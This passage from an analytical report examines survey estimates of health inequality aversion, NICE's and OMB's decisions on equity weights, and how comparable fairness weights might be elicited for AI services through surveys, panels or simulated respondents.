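The questions are hard, and many people answer them in ways that don't reveal a switching point, for example by going back and forth between A and B. Shimamoto and colleagues could use only 46% of their 965 responses. *Adapting a Benefit Trade-Off Instrument to Measure Health Inequality Aversion*, by Ricci, Kowal and colleagues, describes how the team behind the larger American survey revised its questionnaire. The share of valid responses rose from 33% in the first pilot to 63%. In Uganda it was 98%, but interviewers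 there explained each question and included only people they judged able to understand it.

The Dutch researchers let everyone finish the survey and checked the quality of the responses afterwards. To be included in the main analysis, participants had to correctly answer at least one of two questions about reading graphs and at least three of five about the programmes, spend at least five minutes on the survey, avoid contradicting themselves in an extra question, and give a usable pattern of answers. Only 472 of the 1,101 participants met all these criteria.

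These checks mattered most for extreme responses. Among people who gave usable responses but did poorly on the first four checks, 18% chose A every time and 20% chose B every time. Among people who got every graph and comprehension question right and passed the other checks, the figures were 1% and 5%. This contrast suggests that many extreme responses come from people who misunderstood the task or hurried through it, though some people may sincerely hold extreme views.

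How quickly people answered may also have affected the American results. When Shimamoto and colleagues looked only at people who spent at least ten minutes on the survey beyond the length of its video, the median ε fell from 9.1 to 6.2. Among those who spent at least fifteen extra minutes, it was 4.5, which implies a weight of 2.6, compared with 7.2 for the full sample. This last group had only 104 people, and they may have differed from the others in ways besides the time they took.

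Screening makes the answers more reliable but the sample less like the public. In the Netherlands, fewer than half of the respondents passed, and younger, richer and more educated people were more likely to pass. Robson and colleagues reweighted the remaining sample by age, sex and education, but this can't correct for any differences in opinion within those groups between people who understood the graphs and people who didn't.

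### Teaching people about the trade-off

A better explanation might help more people give a considered answer. *E‐learning and health inequality aversion* (Cookson, Ali and colleagues, 2018) tested two ways of providing one. The researchers invited 60 people from York to one of two day-long events and randomly assigned them to a paper questionnaire or an interactive spreadsheet, which had a slider and immediately showed how each choice would affect total health and inequality. Everyone answered once, watched an animated debate between characters with different views, and answered again.

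Before the video, 76% of the paper group gave absolute priority to the poorest fifth or went further and levelled down, accepting losses just to narrow the gap. After it, 21% did. Most who changed their minds then gave the poorest fifth extra weight but still counted gains to the richest.

The spreadsheet group answered differently. Even before the video, only 23% gave absolute priority to the poorest fifth or levelled down, but 27% favoured the richest fifth, which nobody in the paper group did. Cookson and colleagues suspect that the slider may have been partly responsible, because it started at the end of the scale that favoured the rich. After the video, the median ε was 10.9 in the paper group and 5.4 in the spreadsheet group, implying weights of 7.0 and 2.6. Answers to the same questions differed as much between the two formats as between England and the Netherlands.

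It is hard to tell how much people learned from the video and how much it simply persuaded them. It labelled its strictest egalitarian character a "Socialist", which may have put some viewers off. The character who argued for a compromise was called "pragmatic" and spoke last and longest. But the egalitarian spoke first and was the only character to speak twice. Cookson and colleagues acknowledge these possible biases and do not claim that answers after the video are closer to the truth. They point out that anyone can inspect a video and judge its fairness, which is harder with a live presentation.

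The English, Ugandan and American researchers all showed their respondents a video of this kind. Without one, the national medians might have been much higher or impossible to express as an ε.

### People who level down and people who favour the rich

Levelling down remained common in some surveys even after a video:

| Response | England | Uganda | US, Shimamoto and colleagues | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
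| Favours the better-off group | 16% | 0% | 33% | 3% |
| Maximises total health | 3% | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| Gives the worse off extra weight | 51% | 79% | 21% | 73% |
| Counts only the worse off | 4% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Levels down | 27% | 20% | 41% | 14% |

In question 6, people who level down choose B, which takes four years from the better-off group and gives the worse-off group nothing. In the American survey, most of them also chose B in question 7, where it leaves both groups worse off. Some economists treat these answers as real preferences and have designed welfare functions that can fall when people's health improves.

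Another explanation, from Cookson and colleagues, is that respondents may treat equality as a sacred value that they refuse to trade for anything, or think only about the gap and overlook the total. The wording may also make levelling down seem less harsh than it is. Because the questions start from current health and describe only gains, choosing B looks like withholding a benefit from the better-off group rather than harming it.

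If people level down because the question feels unreal, they should do so less in a more realistic setting. Comerford, Tufte-Hewett and Bridger (2023), in *Public Preferences to Trade-off Gains in Total Health for Health Equality*, tested this with 495 people in the United States and the UK. They compared the usual abstract scenario with one about rationing healthcare during the COVID-19 pandemic, presented as a real and current necessity. Respondents were less inclined to level down in the pandemic scenario. The researchers conclude that, at least for the pandemic, earlier surveys had overestimated how much health the public would sacrifice for equality. But the pandemic was an unusual emergency, and people may be more willing to sacrifice total health in ordinary times.

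Favouring the better off is even harder to explain as a considered view. A person who chooses A in question 1 rejects a programme that produces more health in total and also narrows the gap. Someone might do so because they believe the better-off group deserves its advantage, but choosing A every time is also an easy way to finish a survey. In the American survey, 30% of valid respondents chose A every time and another 35% chose B every time, so almost two thirds gave the same answer to all seven questions.

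Shimamoto and colleagues suggest that political polarisation may explain part of this split, though they had no data on respondents' politics. The other American survey, which required people to pass comprehension tests before answering, found the same median response, but the answers were much less polarised. Only 9% favoured the better-off group, and 27% gave the same answer throughout. The two surveys also described the groups differently, so screening may not account for the whole difference.

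### Naming the groups

The Dutch researchers asked the questions twice to separate concern about unequal health from concern about poverty. In the first round the groups were anonymous. The second round kept the same healthy years and programmes but identified the groups as the richest and poorest fifths of the population. The first round gives a person's ε, and any change in their switching point in the second gives a direct equity weight for income.

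Suppose someone chooses B four times in the first round and five times in the second. Their ε is 5.36, and explaining the extra choice requires a direct weight of about 2.9 for the poorest fifth. Multiplying this by the indirect weight of 2.6 gives a total weight of more than 7.

In the main sample, about 88% of participants would give up some total health for equality in the first round, and about 90% in the second. Income weights can be calculated only for people who gave up less than four healthy years in both rounds. Of these, 52% gave the same answers in both rounds, which makes them neutral. Another 31% gave the poor extra weight, and 18% gave the rich extra weight. Some of the changes between rounds are probably noise, since people who are unsure where to switch may choose differently the second time. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so the clearest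 evidence of extra concern for the poor is the 13-point difference between those who favored the poor and those who favored the rich. On this evidence, an indirect weight based on health comes closer to most people's views than a direct weight for low income.

The labels seem to matter more in the UK studies that McNamara and colleagues reviewed. When researchers named rich and poor groups or social classes, the weights they calculated were usually about seven or more. The weights were lower when researchers described people only by their health or age at death. In one such study, respondents valued extra life for someone who would otherwise die at 60 about 1.4 times as much as for someone who would otherwise die at 80. In another, the weight was 0.94, which slightly favours the longer-lived person.

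However, the studies also used different methods. All four benefit trade-off studies in the review named the social groups, while studies that asked people to choose between individual patients or compare detailed profiles mostly did not. The high weights could therefore come from the type of question instead of the labels. The Dutch survey avoids this problem by asking the same people the same questions twice, and it found the same median both times. But the anonymous round always came first, so people may have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent.

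Respondents' own position can also affect their answers once they know who the groups are. In the Dutch survey, people who felt closer to the poor than to the rich gave up more health for equality, but only if they were classified as selfish, based on how much of a hypothetical €1,000 prize they would donate. In Slejko and colleagues' American survey, people who placed themselves in the better-off group had a median ε of 5.97, compared with 12.12 for everyone else.

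McNamara and colleagues found limited evidence that people care more about a gap in QALYs caused by shorter lives than about an equally large gap caused by poorer quality of life. If they do, a single ε for QALYs misrepresents their views because it treats both gaps alike.

Some of the other UK results are difficult to reconcile. The review of 15 studies found support for inequality aversion in eight, none in two and mixed evidence in five. In one study, 92% of respondents thought a poor patient and a rich one should have equal priority for treatment, even though the poor patient's life expectancy was 15 years shorter. In another, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, consulted a panel of citizens. Of the panel, 60% wanted to focus resources on the most disadvantaged, but 83% also agreed with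 concentrating them where they would have the greatest impact on the whole population.

### One number for divided opinion

Researchers report the median because they can't calculate a mean ε when some people's ε is infinite or doesn't exist. The median also has a democratic justification, because the side the median respondent supports will normally win a vote between a policy that is better for total health and one that is better for equality. Robson and colleagues used each Dutch participant's answers to infer which side they would favour in the earlier choice between one extra year for the poorer half of the population and two for the richer half. Between 66% and 71% would favour the poorer half, depending on how the researchers modelled preferences.

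The median is less informative when opinion splits. In the American survey by Shimamoto and colleagues, only 8% of valid respondents gave answers matching the median ε of 9.1. A third favoured the richest fifth, while 45% either counted only the poorest fifth or levelled down. A weight of 7 therefore does not represent the views of most Americans.

The result also depends on how researchers treat people who always chose A or always chose B. Removing both groups would leave the American median unchanged, because they are similar in size. If only those who always chose B were removed, the median respondent would slightly favour the rich. If only those who always chose A were removed, the median respondent would level down and have no ε.

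We can also summarise the responses by averaging the number of healthy years that people would give up. This average can include every response pattern if we accept the limits of −1.5 and 5.5 years that researchers assign to the two most extreme ones. Calculated from the published distributions, it is about 2.4 years in both the Dutch survey and this American one, close to the 2.5 years that correspond to a weight of 2.6. Americans look considerably more averse to inequality than the Dutch when we compare medians (3.5 and 2.5 years), but not when we compare averages. Like the medians, the averages hide the polarisation in the responses.

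### The case for using the answers

Researchers largely accept these problems. *Eliciting Trade-Offs Between Equity and Efficiency*, a review of 77 papers covering 29 countries, found that methods varied widely and preferences for equity were mixed. *Validity, Reliability, and Framing Effects in Equity-Efficiency Trade-Off Studies*, another review, notes that there is still no standard way to ask the questions and that the variation in results raises doubts about their robustness. Boujaoude, Devlin and colleagues (2026) list validity and representativeness among the open problems, but believe methods can improve enough for the estimates to inform decisions routinely.

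Their defenders argue that decision-makers need a value for ε and already use one, since simply adding up QALYs sets it to zero. McNamara and colleagues argue that continuing to do this is also a choice, and that it conflicts with the evidence of what the public wants. That evidence shows the direction of people's preferences much more clearly than their strength. In all five surveys in the table of national estimates, most valid respondents would give up some total health for equality, from 66% in one American survey to 100% in the Ugandan one.

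Some evidence also suggests that the answers reflect real opinions. The Dutch researchers separately asked participants to rate, from 0 to 10, whether improving overall health mattered more than reducing inequality. People who put more emphasis on overall health gave up fewer years for equality, and this rating explained about a fifth of the variation in their answers. The relationship is moderate, and people answered both questions in the same sitting, but it would be unlikely if most had chosen programmes at random.

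Cookson and colleagues propose using the estimates as benchmarks to help policymakers keep their decisions reasonably close to the public's values. Shimamoto and colleagues found medians from 9.1 to 13.9 when they compared the United States, the UK and Japan. They suggest that other rich countries without their own surveys could use these medians, though they would prefer national estimates. The Dutch median is well below that range, so a benchmark borrowed from other countries could be wrong even for a country that seems similar.

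A rough benchmark is enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. Robson and colleagues illustrate this in their English study by comparing two reminders to attend bowel cancer screening. A universal reminder would produce 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people, and a reminder aimed at poorer areas would produce 3,850 but spread them more equally. The targeted reminder is the better choice when ε exceeds 8. The English median of 10.95 therefore supports it, as would the medians from Uganda and both American surveys, while the Dutch median supports the universal reminder.

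For cases like this, McNamara and colleagues recommend that analysts report results for several values of ε. They also suggest that a public body such as NICE set an official reference value, perhaps with help from a citizens' panel, so that analyses are comparable. NICE has since declined to use the survey estimates in this way.

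## Whether weights for AI systems could be elicited in the same way

We found no survey that estimates ε for an AI service, though one may exist. Researchers have asked people how AI should divide benefits, but their questions mostly show which option people prefer, not how much total benefit they would give up to get it.

### Choosing before knowing your position

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested a thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing what position they will have in it. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three computer-controlled players, which most participants believed were human, and could earn a bonus for a larger harvest. Some players' fields had many more trees than others. Participants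 instructed an AI assistant either to collect as many trees as possible, which helped players in the densest fields, or to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards.

In the first study, the odds of helping the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high among people who did not know their field. In the next three, they were 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. The fifth study kept the charts of each option's results but replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

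The researchers also gave participants a new field and asked which instruction they would choose next time. In the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their field still chose to help the disadvantaged when doing so would now leave them worse off, compared with 30% of those who had known their field.

People might help the poorest field only as insurance, in case it turns out to be theirs. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in these choices, while mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51%. This comparison probably overstates the role of fairness, because people explained their choices afterwards and may have been justifying them. Not knowing their field made participants more likely to help the disadvantaged even when they knew the other players were bots, so concern for other people can't be the whole explanation.

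A choice between two options gives only a bound on ε, even if it is made purely out of fairness. In the three-policy example, P gives the groups rewards of 0.90 and 0.50, and R gives both 0.70. Someone who chose R over P would have an ε above about 4.6, but it could be 5 or infinite. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing more principles, including ones that guarantee a minimum and then maximise the total.

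### Questions about equity and accuracy

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, asked 1,649 American adults to choose between safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity in ten scenarios. Only 7.6% put equity first, fewer than any other value. This does not mean that the public has a low ε, because three of the four equity scenarios concern loan approvals, a minority-owned building contractor and a student's paper on racial achievement gaps. People could reject the equity option in all three and still want an assistant to serve everyone equally well.

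Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked more directly about unequal performance. Their 85 participants, most of whom had some technical background, considered a hospital system for detecting cancer. In one question, separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both groups, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

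When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the unequal system the highest average fairness rating, even though a system that is 88% accurate for both groups is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. The unequal system's lead over this better system was statistically weak, but any lead is surprising. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged each system against the original gap. The lead was also less clear when the group with better results had supplied more training data, perhaps because participants then saw the gap as a fault in data collection. However, someone might call the unequal system fair but still want the hospital to use the better one.

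### Why choices between patients are not weights

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 100 people online which characteristics should affect a patient's priority. They then asked another 289 people to choose between patients who differed in age, drinking and general health, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers.

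A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problems scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24. These scores mean only that about 81% of people are expected to choose the first patient. If everyone slightly preferred the first patient, the gap between the scores would be even larger. Used as equity weights, the scores would make the first patient count more than four times as much as the second. Bradley-Terry rewards have the same problem.

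Freedman and colleagues did not ask respondents to choose between one patient and several, so they used the scores only to break ties between plans with equal numbers of transplants. In simulations, replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order barely changed who received a kidney. A ranking is enough to break ties, but a developer deciding how much to sacrifice for a worse-served group needs to ask respondents how much benefit to others they would give up to help that group.

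### A draft question for an assistant

A benefit trade-off question for an assistant could read as follows:

> An AI assistant answers health questions for two groups of the same size. Both groups ask the same number of questions, about equally serious problems. The assistant gives correct and usable answers to 80 of every 100 questions from Group H and 60 of every 100 from Group L. The developer can make one of two changes. Change A would raise these numbers to 87 for Group H and 63 for Group L. Change B would raise them to 83 for Group H and 65 for Group L. Which should the developer choose?

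Further questions would lower Group L's result under change B from 68 to 62, copying the gains in the Dutch health survey. Someone who chooses B at 65 and A at 64 has a switching point of 64.5. This person would give up 2.5 correct answers in every 200 questions (100 from each group) for a more equal result.

The developer could also describe the same changes as reductions in errors. Group L now gets 40 wrong or unusable answers per hundred and Group H gets 20. At the switching point, change A leaves Group L with 37 and Group H with 13, while change B leaves them with 35.5 and 17. To calculate ε, we raise each group's error rate to the power 1 + ε, add the results, and find the value of ε at which the two changes have equal totals. The weight on Group L relative to Group H is then the ratio of Group L's error rate to Group H's, raised to the power ε.

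| Answers | ε from successes | Weight on Group L | ε from errors | Weight on Group L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B three times, then A | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B four times, then A | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| B five times, then A | 7.1 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 5.0 |

The same answers give values of ε about three times as high when the calculation uses successes instead of errors. The weights differ less, because both calculations start from the same trade-off. The danger is in using an ε from one scale on the other. A developer who applied the success version's 3.4 to error rates would give Group L a weight of more than 10. The wording might also change people's answers, since 40 errors against 20 sounds worse than 60 successes against 80. A survey could test this by showing each version to a random half of its respondents.

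The number of correct answers has a clear zero point, but zero correct answers may not mean zero benefit. A wrong answer about chest pain can leave someone worse off than no answer, and it does less harm to a person who can easily see a doctor. The survey could cover only questions where a wrong answer merely wastes time, but it would then leave out the cases that matter most.

The starting levels in the survey should come from measurements of a real assistant. The survey should also test gaps of different sizes, because answers to the health surveys hardly varied with the size of the gap.

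The assistant serves Group L worse than Group H, but Group L could still be richer or healthier. The Dutch approach of asking first about anonymous groups and then about named ones would help separate concern about bad service from concern about poverty. The results from Tong and colleagues suggest that researchers should also tell respondents why the assistant serves Group L worse.

Respondents know that a health service has a limited budget, but they may not believe that a large technology company has to choose between two groups. The survey question therefore needs a believable conflict, such as a single refusal threshold that affects both groups.

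A national health service can survey the public that pays for it and uses it, but an assistant with users in many countries has no single public to survey. Suppose everyone in one country chooses B four times and everyone in another chooses B five times. If 70% of users live in the first country but 60% of the two countries' combined population lives in the second, the median user's answers imply a weight of 2.7 and the median person's imply 7.6. A developer could publish both results and check whether they lead to different policies.

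### Panels and past decisions

A small panel can spend much longer on these questions than survey respondents can. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that matches surplus food with organisations such as food pantries. Its staff had been sending 70% of donations to 20% of the recipient organisations. The panel began with 23 participants, drawn from the staff, food donors, volunteer drivers and recipient organisations.

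Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty and other characteristics. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices, and 15 participants also wrote their own scoring rules and chose whether the rules or the fitted model represented them better. For each donation, the participants' models ranked the possible recipients and a Borda count combined the rankings. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used a large dataset on moral dilemmas with about 14 comparisons per voter. Many of the food panel's members answered as many as 100, which provided much more information about each person.

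The extra time also revealed inconsistencies in individuals' own preferences. One manager's written rule favoured poorer areas, but her choices between pairs put more emphasis on travel time. After comparing the two, she kept the model based on her choices. A survey using only one method would have missed the conflict.

Lee and colleagues tested the resulting algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini coefficient, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 68 to 42, and the median journey fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Because the algorithm improved both equality and efficiency, the test doesn't show how much extra driving the panel would accept for a fairer spread. The panel's choices produced weights directly on characteristics such as poverty, not a value of ε.

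A developer could instead try to infer ε from past decisions. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) prove that this is possible in principle if the decision-maker follows a power function like Atkinson's and the analyst knows how much each person benefits from each option. They simulated a decision-maker choosing between food recipients, using benefit scores estimated for 18 people connected with 412 Food Rescue. Estimates based on choices between pairs varied considerably when the true ε was 2.6, and varied less when it was −0.6, a value that favours the better off. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing ε has less effect on predicted choices when it is above 1.

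In the three-policy example, Q is the best policy at every ε from about 0.7 to 22.5, so a decision-maker with an ε of 1 would make the same choice as one with an ε of 20.

Past decisions may not reflect anyone's values. Lee and colleagues attribute the old pattern of food donations partly to staff remembering organisations they had recently helped. An analyst who assumed the pattern was deliberate could conclude that the charity wanted to concentrate donations on a few recipients. Similarly, an AI developer's past models may reflect whatever data was cheapest to collect. Weights inferred from past decisions are therefore more useful for describing what a developer has been doing than for deciding what it should do.

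### Manipulation, self-interest and missing people

A single respondent has almost no influence on a national median, and someone above the median can't raise it by giving a more extreme answer. The people who write the survey have much more influence, because they choose its wording, its starting levels and the rules for excluding responses. Individual members have more influence in a small panel. At 412 Food Rescue, for example, the participants gave the staff 46% of the voting power, so each of the three staff members had about 15%. The developer can manipulate weights inferred from past decisions by selecting which decisions to include, but users can't easily do so.

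Majority self-interest is a bigger problem for surveys. If 80% of users belong to the better-served group, a survey that names the groups will mostly reach people who would lose from a higher weight on the worse-served group. Following the veil-of-ignorance experiments, a survey could ask about anonymous groups first, although native English speakers might guess which group is theirs. A panel can give each group a fixed share of the votes regardless of its size, but someone still has to choose the shares. Weights inferred from past decisions reflect the interests of the people who made those decisions.

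Efforts to elicit weights can easily leave out people who don't use the assistant. An online survey misses people without internet access, who may also have gained least from AI. Face-to-face interviews, like those in the Ugandan health survey, could reach them at a higher cost. The food panel left out the people who ate the donated food. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally did not know how the food reached them, and that the charity did not have their contact details. Staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Records of past decisions have the largest gap, because a developer's data contain no measure of benefit for people who have never used its product.

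A representative survey, including non-users, could set a plausible range for ε, and a panel could then compare policies trained at several values within it. Unlike survey respondents, the panel would see how each value affects the system's answers. This would limit the panel's power, but someone other than the developer should write the survey and choose the panel.

### Simulated respondents

Some researchers have proposed using language models in place of human subjects. A developer could ask a model to answer the draft question thousands of times, in the role of a different person each time. This would cost much less than surveying people in dozens of countries.

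Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models problems that people had answered in a 2007 study. The problems asked how to divide goods between people who valued them differently. In one example, the allocation with the highest total gives two people benefits of 80 and 40. Another gives them 45 and 65, which is best for the worse-off person. A third gives each of them 35 and leaves one item unused. An Atkinson function ranks the first allocation highest when ε is below about 2.1 and the second highest above that. It never ranks the third highest, because both people get less from it than from the second.

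In the 2007 study, people often chose the most equal allocation available. The models rarely did so when they had to propose an allocation, but when they could pick from a list, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose equality. The results of a simulated survey could therefore depend heavily on its format. Telling the models to care about a particular kind of fairness did not make them follow it consistently. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may play assigned roles better.

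More recently, Mitic and colleagues gave their ten scenarios to language models as well as people. Seven of the 23 models in their main comparison put equity first, about four times the share among the human participants. No model put helpfulness or autonomy first, although 37% of people did. The models' priorities covered only about 39% of the human range on each dimension, or about 2% of the volume across all four. Mitic and colleagues tested the models' default answers and did not propose them as substitutes for people. Assigning roles to the models might widen the range, but a developer would need answers from real people to know whether it had widened in the right direction.

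Real answers are hardest to get from the people who matter most here. A model that has learned little about a group may serve its members badly and also simulate their answers badly. The developer's earlier training also shapes what the model says about fairness, so weights based on simulated answers would partly reproduce the developer's past choices.

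## What public bodies did when offered equity weights

Two public bodies have considered using equity weights in official analyses. NICE ruled out weights on health in May 2025. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation for the President, introduced weights on money in November 2023 and withdrew them in early 2025, after a change of administration.

### A gene therapy tests NICE's position

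NICE publishes the reasoning behind its recommendations, including its value judgements. But in *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care*, Shah, Cookson and colleagues found these judgements less specific and systematic about equity than about cost-effectiveness. The York consultancy YHEC (2023) similarly criticised NICE's committees for discussing health inequality without always making clear how it affected their recommendations.

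In 2020, a NICE working group considered an explicit adjustment for health inequality. It concluded that there might be a moral case for placing a higher value on treatments that reduce inequality, but that designing the adjustment would take more work. NICE's *Health inequalities modular update* (2025), a staff report, traces the later decisions to this conclusion.

The question became practical in 2023, when a company asked NICE to recommend exa-cel, a gene therapy for a severe form of beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. Patients typically need a blood transfusion every three or four weeks. In the UK, the disorder is most common among people of Pakistani, Indian and Bangladeshi origin and disproportionately affects people in deprived areas.

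The company divided the eligible patients by neighbourhood deprivation and weighted each group's benefits and costs using an ε of 11. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, the independent reviewers preferred 3.5. Both values came from surveys by Robson and colleagues. People in England's most deprived fifth can expect 66.4 healthy years, compared with 77.6 in the least deprived fifth. Given those figures, a QALY in the most deprived fifth counts about 5.6 times as much as one in the least deprived if ε is 11, and about 1.7 times as much if ε is 3.5.

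NICE's technical team told the committee that its manual did not allow such an adjustment, so the committee looked at the company's results without the weights. It still made allowances for inequality by accepting more uncertainty than usual in the clinical evidence and a higher cost per QALY than it otherwise would have, though the published discussion doesn't give the size of the increase. Its preferred cost estimate was still too high for routine use, so the committee recommended exa-cel only under managed access, which makes a treatment available while the company collects more data.

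The reviewers also warned that exa-cel might widen health inequality, because paying for it would mean giving up other care. The effect on inequality depends on which patients would lose that care, so a high ε would not settle the question.

NICE does give extra weight, of 1.2 or 1.7, to QALYs gained by people with the most severe conditions. It measures severity by how many QALYs a patient loses to the condition and what share of their expected total that is. The company asked for a weight of 1.2 for exa-cel, and the committee refused. At NICE's standard discount rate, the company's own model estimated a loss of 9.5 QALYs, or 42% of the expected total, well below what NICE requires for that weight.

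The company's inequality weight depended on where a patient lived, whereas a severity weight depends only on the patient's health prospects. The inequality weight was indirect, but it was based on average levels of health for social groups, so two equally ill patients from different neighbourhoods would have received different weights.

### NICE's reasons

NICE's *Health Inequalities Update* (2024), the October 2024 plan for revising the manual, excluded inequality weights three months before the public consultation. The staff report of January 2025 gave the reasons. Estimates of inequality aversion varied widely, and researchers had used such different methods that it was unclear what the surveys were measuring. Nobody had established a conceptual basis for using the estimates in NICE's recommendations. Finally, weights would build one set of social preferences into the analysis, and NICE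 might find them hard to change if, as it thought likely, new evidence supported different ones.

NICE accepted that the UK public would give up some total health to reduce inequality. It used the surveys as evidence of public support for taking inequality into account, but not to decide how much inequality should count. It also declined, for the time being, to commission more research on weights.

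The variation between estimates is a good reason not to adopt a single number, but a weaker reason to leave weights out altogether, because equal weights are also a choice, as McNamara and colleagues argue. NICE responds that its committees don't have to follow the unweighted result.

The concern about changing the weights later is more specific to NICE. Companies plan their research and prices around its rules, and a company that lost money because ε changed would have a reason to challenge the change. However, NICE does revise other numbers that depend on public surveys, including the values it uses to score quality of life.

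### What committees can do instead

According to NICE's *Support document* (2025), "Health inequality aversion weights should not be applied to QALYs". The rule covers fixed weights for social groups and formulas such as the Atkinson function. Companies may instead submit an unweighted distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, with results for each fifth of the population ranked by neighbourhood deprivation.

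An unweighted analysis still depends on assumptions about who loses when the health service spends money on a new treatment. NICE's main scenario divides the loss equally, with 20% for each fifth of the population ranked by deprivation. In its "moderate gradient" scenario, the most deprived fifth bears 24% and the least deprived 16%. Suppose a treatment produces 1,000 QALYs, with 260 going to the most deprived fifth and 140 to the least deprived, and displaces care worth 900 QALYs. With an equal split, the most deprived fifth gains 80 QALYs overall and the least deprived loses 40. Under the moderate gradient, the most deprived fifth gains 44 and the least deprived loses 4.

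| Assumption about displaced care | Most deprived fifth, net | Least deprived fifth, net | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | +80 | −40 | 120 |
| Moderate gradient | +44 | −4 | 48 |

The change of assumption removes more than half of the apparent reduction in inequality, before anyone has chosen a value for ε.

NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) explains that if a committee judges a treatment's effect on inequality to be substantial, it can accept a higher cost per QALY for a treatment that narrows inequality and require a lower one for a treatment that widens it. The usual range in May 2025 was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The committee decides how much to adjust the figure based on the size of the effect, the uncertainty around it, the social characteristics involved and the causes of the inequality. It can't recommend a treatment for only some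 social groups.

One respondent to the consultation pointed out that this discretion is a form of implicit weighting. If a committee that would normally accept £30,000 per QALY accepts £36,000 because a treatment narrows inequality, it is counting each QALY from that treatment as 1.2 QALYs. NICE replied that its committees' judgements are too varied to compare with a fixed weight. This is a fair description, but it means only that the implicit weight changes from case to case.

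In Cookson's sickle cell example, a committee that approved the medicine at its cost of £40,000 per QALY would reach the same decision as an analyst who used an ε of 8 or more, but the committee would not have to name or defend a value for ε.

### Critics who wanted more and critics who wanted less

NICE received 135 comments from companies, academics, charities and others. Some respondents wanted explicit weights, arguing that functions such as Atkinson's have a strong conceptual basis. They suggested that NICE use temporary weights while it commissioned better research, as it had done with values for quality of life. NICE replied that it can't calculate a QALY without values for quality of life, whereas analysis of inequality is optional and can be done without weights.

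Other respondents supported the ban because survey estimates vary so much, or because weights would be too prescriptive and add technical complexity. Some saw no need for the new methods and thought NICE's existing approach, based mainly on qualitative evidence, was good enough. Industry respondents stressed the cost of the analysis, which smaller companies might be unable to afford.

Many consultation respondents wanted more detail about the committees' discretion, including what counts as a "substantial" effect and how far a committee could move the threshold. NICE said it wasn't practical to set objective conditions. pharmaphorum's *NICE's health inequalities modular update*, an industry commentary, described the changes that followed the consultation as relatively minor.

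The health economists who developed the method welcomed the outcome, even though NICE had rejected the weights that many of them use. *CHE's health inequality methods used in NICE technology evaluation* (University of York, 2025) predicted a "modest but real difference" to funding decisions.

NICE's staff reported on the first year in NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its July board meeting. They had found two published cases in which a company submitted a quantitative analysis:

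- Pembrolizumab, for a type of advanced cervical cancer. The committee criticised the analysis for covering a broader group of patients than those eligible and for not testing its assumptions. It also considered evidence that cervical cancer is more common and kills more people in deprived areas. It accepted that the drug could reduce inequality and indicated that this could affect the acceptable cost.
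- Zanidatamab, for advanced biliary tract cancer. Eligible patients were spread fairly evenly across the deprivation fifths, and the committee concluded that the drug would have a negligible effect on inequality. It also took into account the number of eligible patients.

The staff had expected few cases, because NICE intends the method for exceptional circumstances and companies need time to prepare the data. Two cases are too few to show whether committees treat similar inequalities alike. The paper doesn't give a figure for the adjustment in the pembrolizumab case, so readers can't work out how much extra weight the committee gave to reducing inequality.

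### American weights on a dollar

OMB uses a document called Circular A-4 to instruct federal agencies on how to estimate the benefits and costs of new regulations. The 2023 revision allowed agencies to multiply each income group's benefits and costs by

weight = (group income / median income)^−1.4.

A dollar for a household with half the median income then counts about 2.6 times as much as a dollar for a median household. The Dutch median ε happens to give the same weight in the earlier health example, where that weight applies to healthy years for people who can expect 62 of them instead of 74.

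Economists estimate the exponent from behaviour such as saving and buying insurance. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, cites a range of 1.2 to 2.0 from recent work. The table shows the weights at both ends of this range and at OMB's value.

| Household income | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 1.4 (OMB) | Exponent 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the median | 5.3 | 7.0 | 16 |
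| Half the median | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4 |
| The median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Four times the median | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Defenders say the weights only correct for differences in what a dollar is worth to different people. Agencies often value a benefit by what people would pay for it. A poor family may offer less than a rich one for the same improvement because it needs the money more, and an unweighted analysis then records a smaller benefit. Acland describes weighting as a way to remove this bias and count everyone's welfare equally. On this argument, the exponent resembles a correction to a reward model that understates one group's gains, rather than an expression of priority for the worse off.

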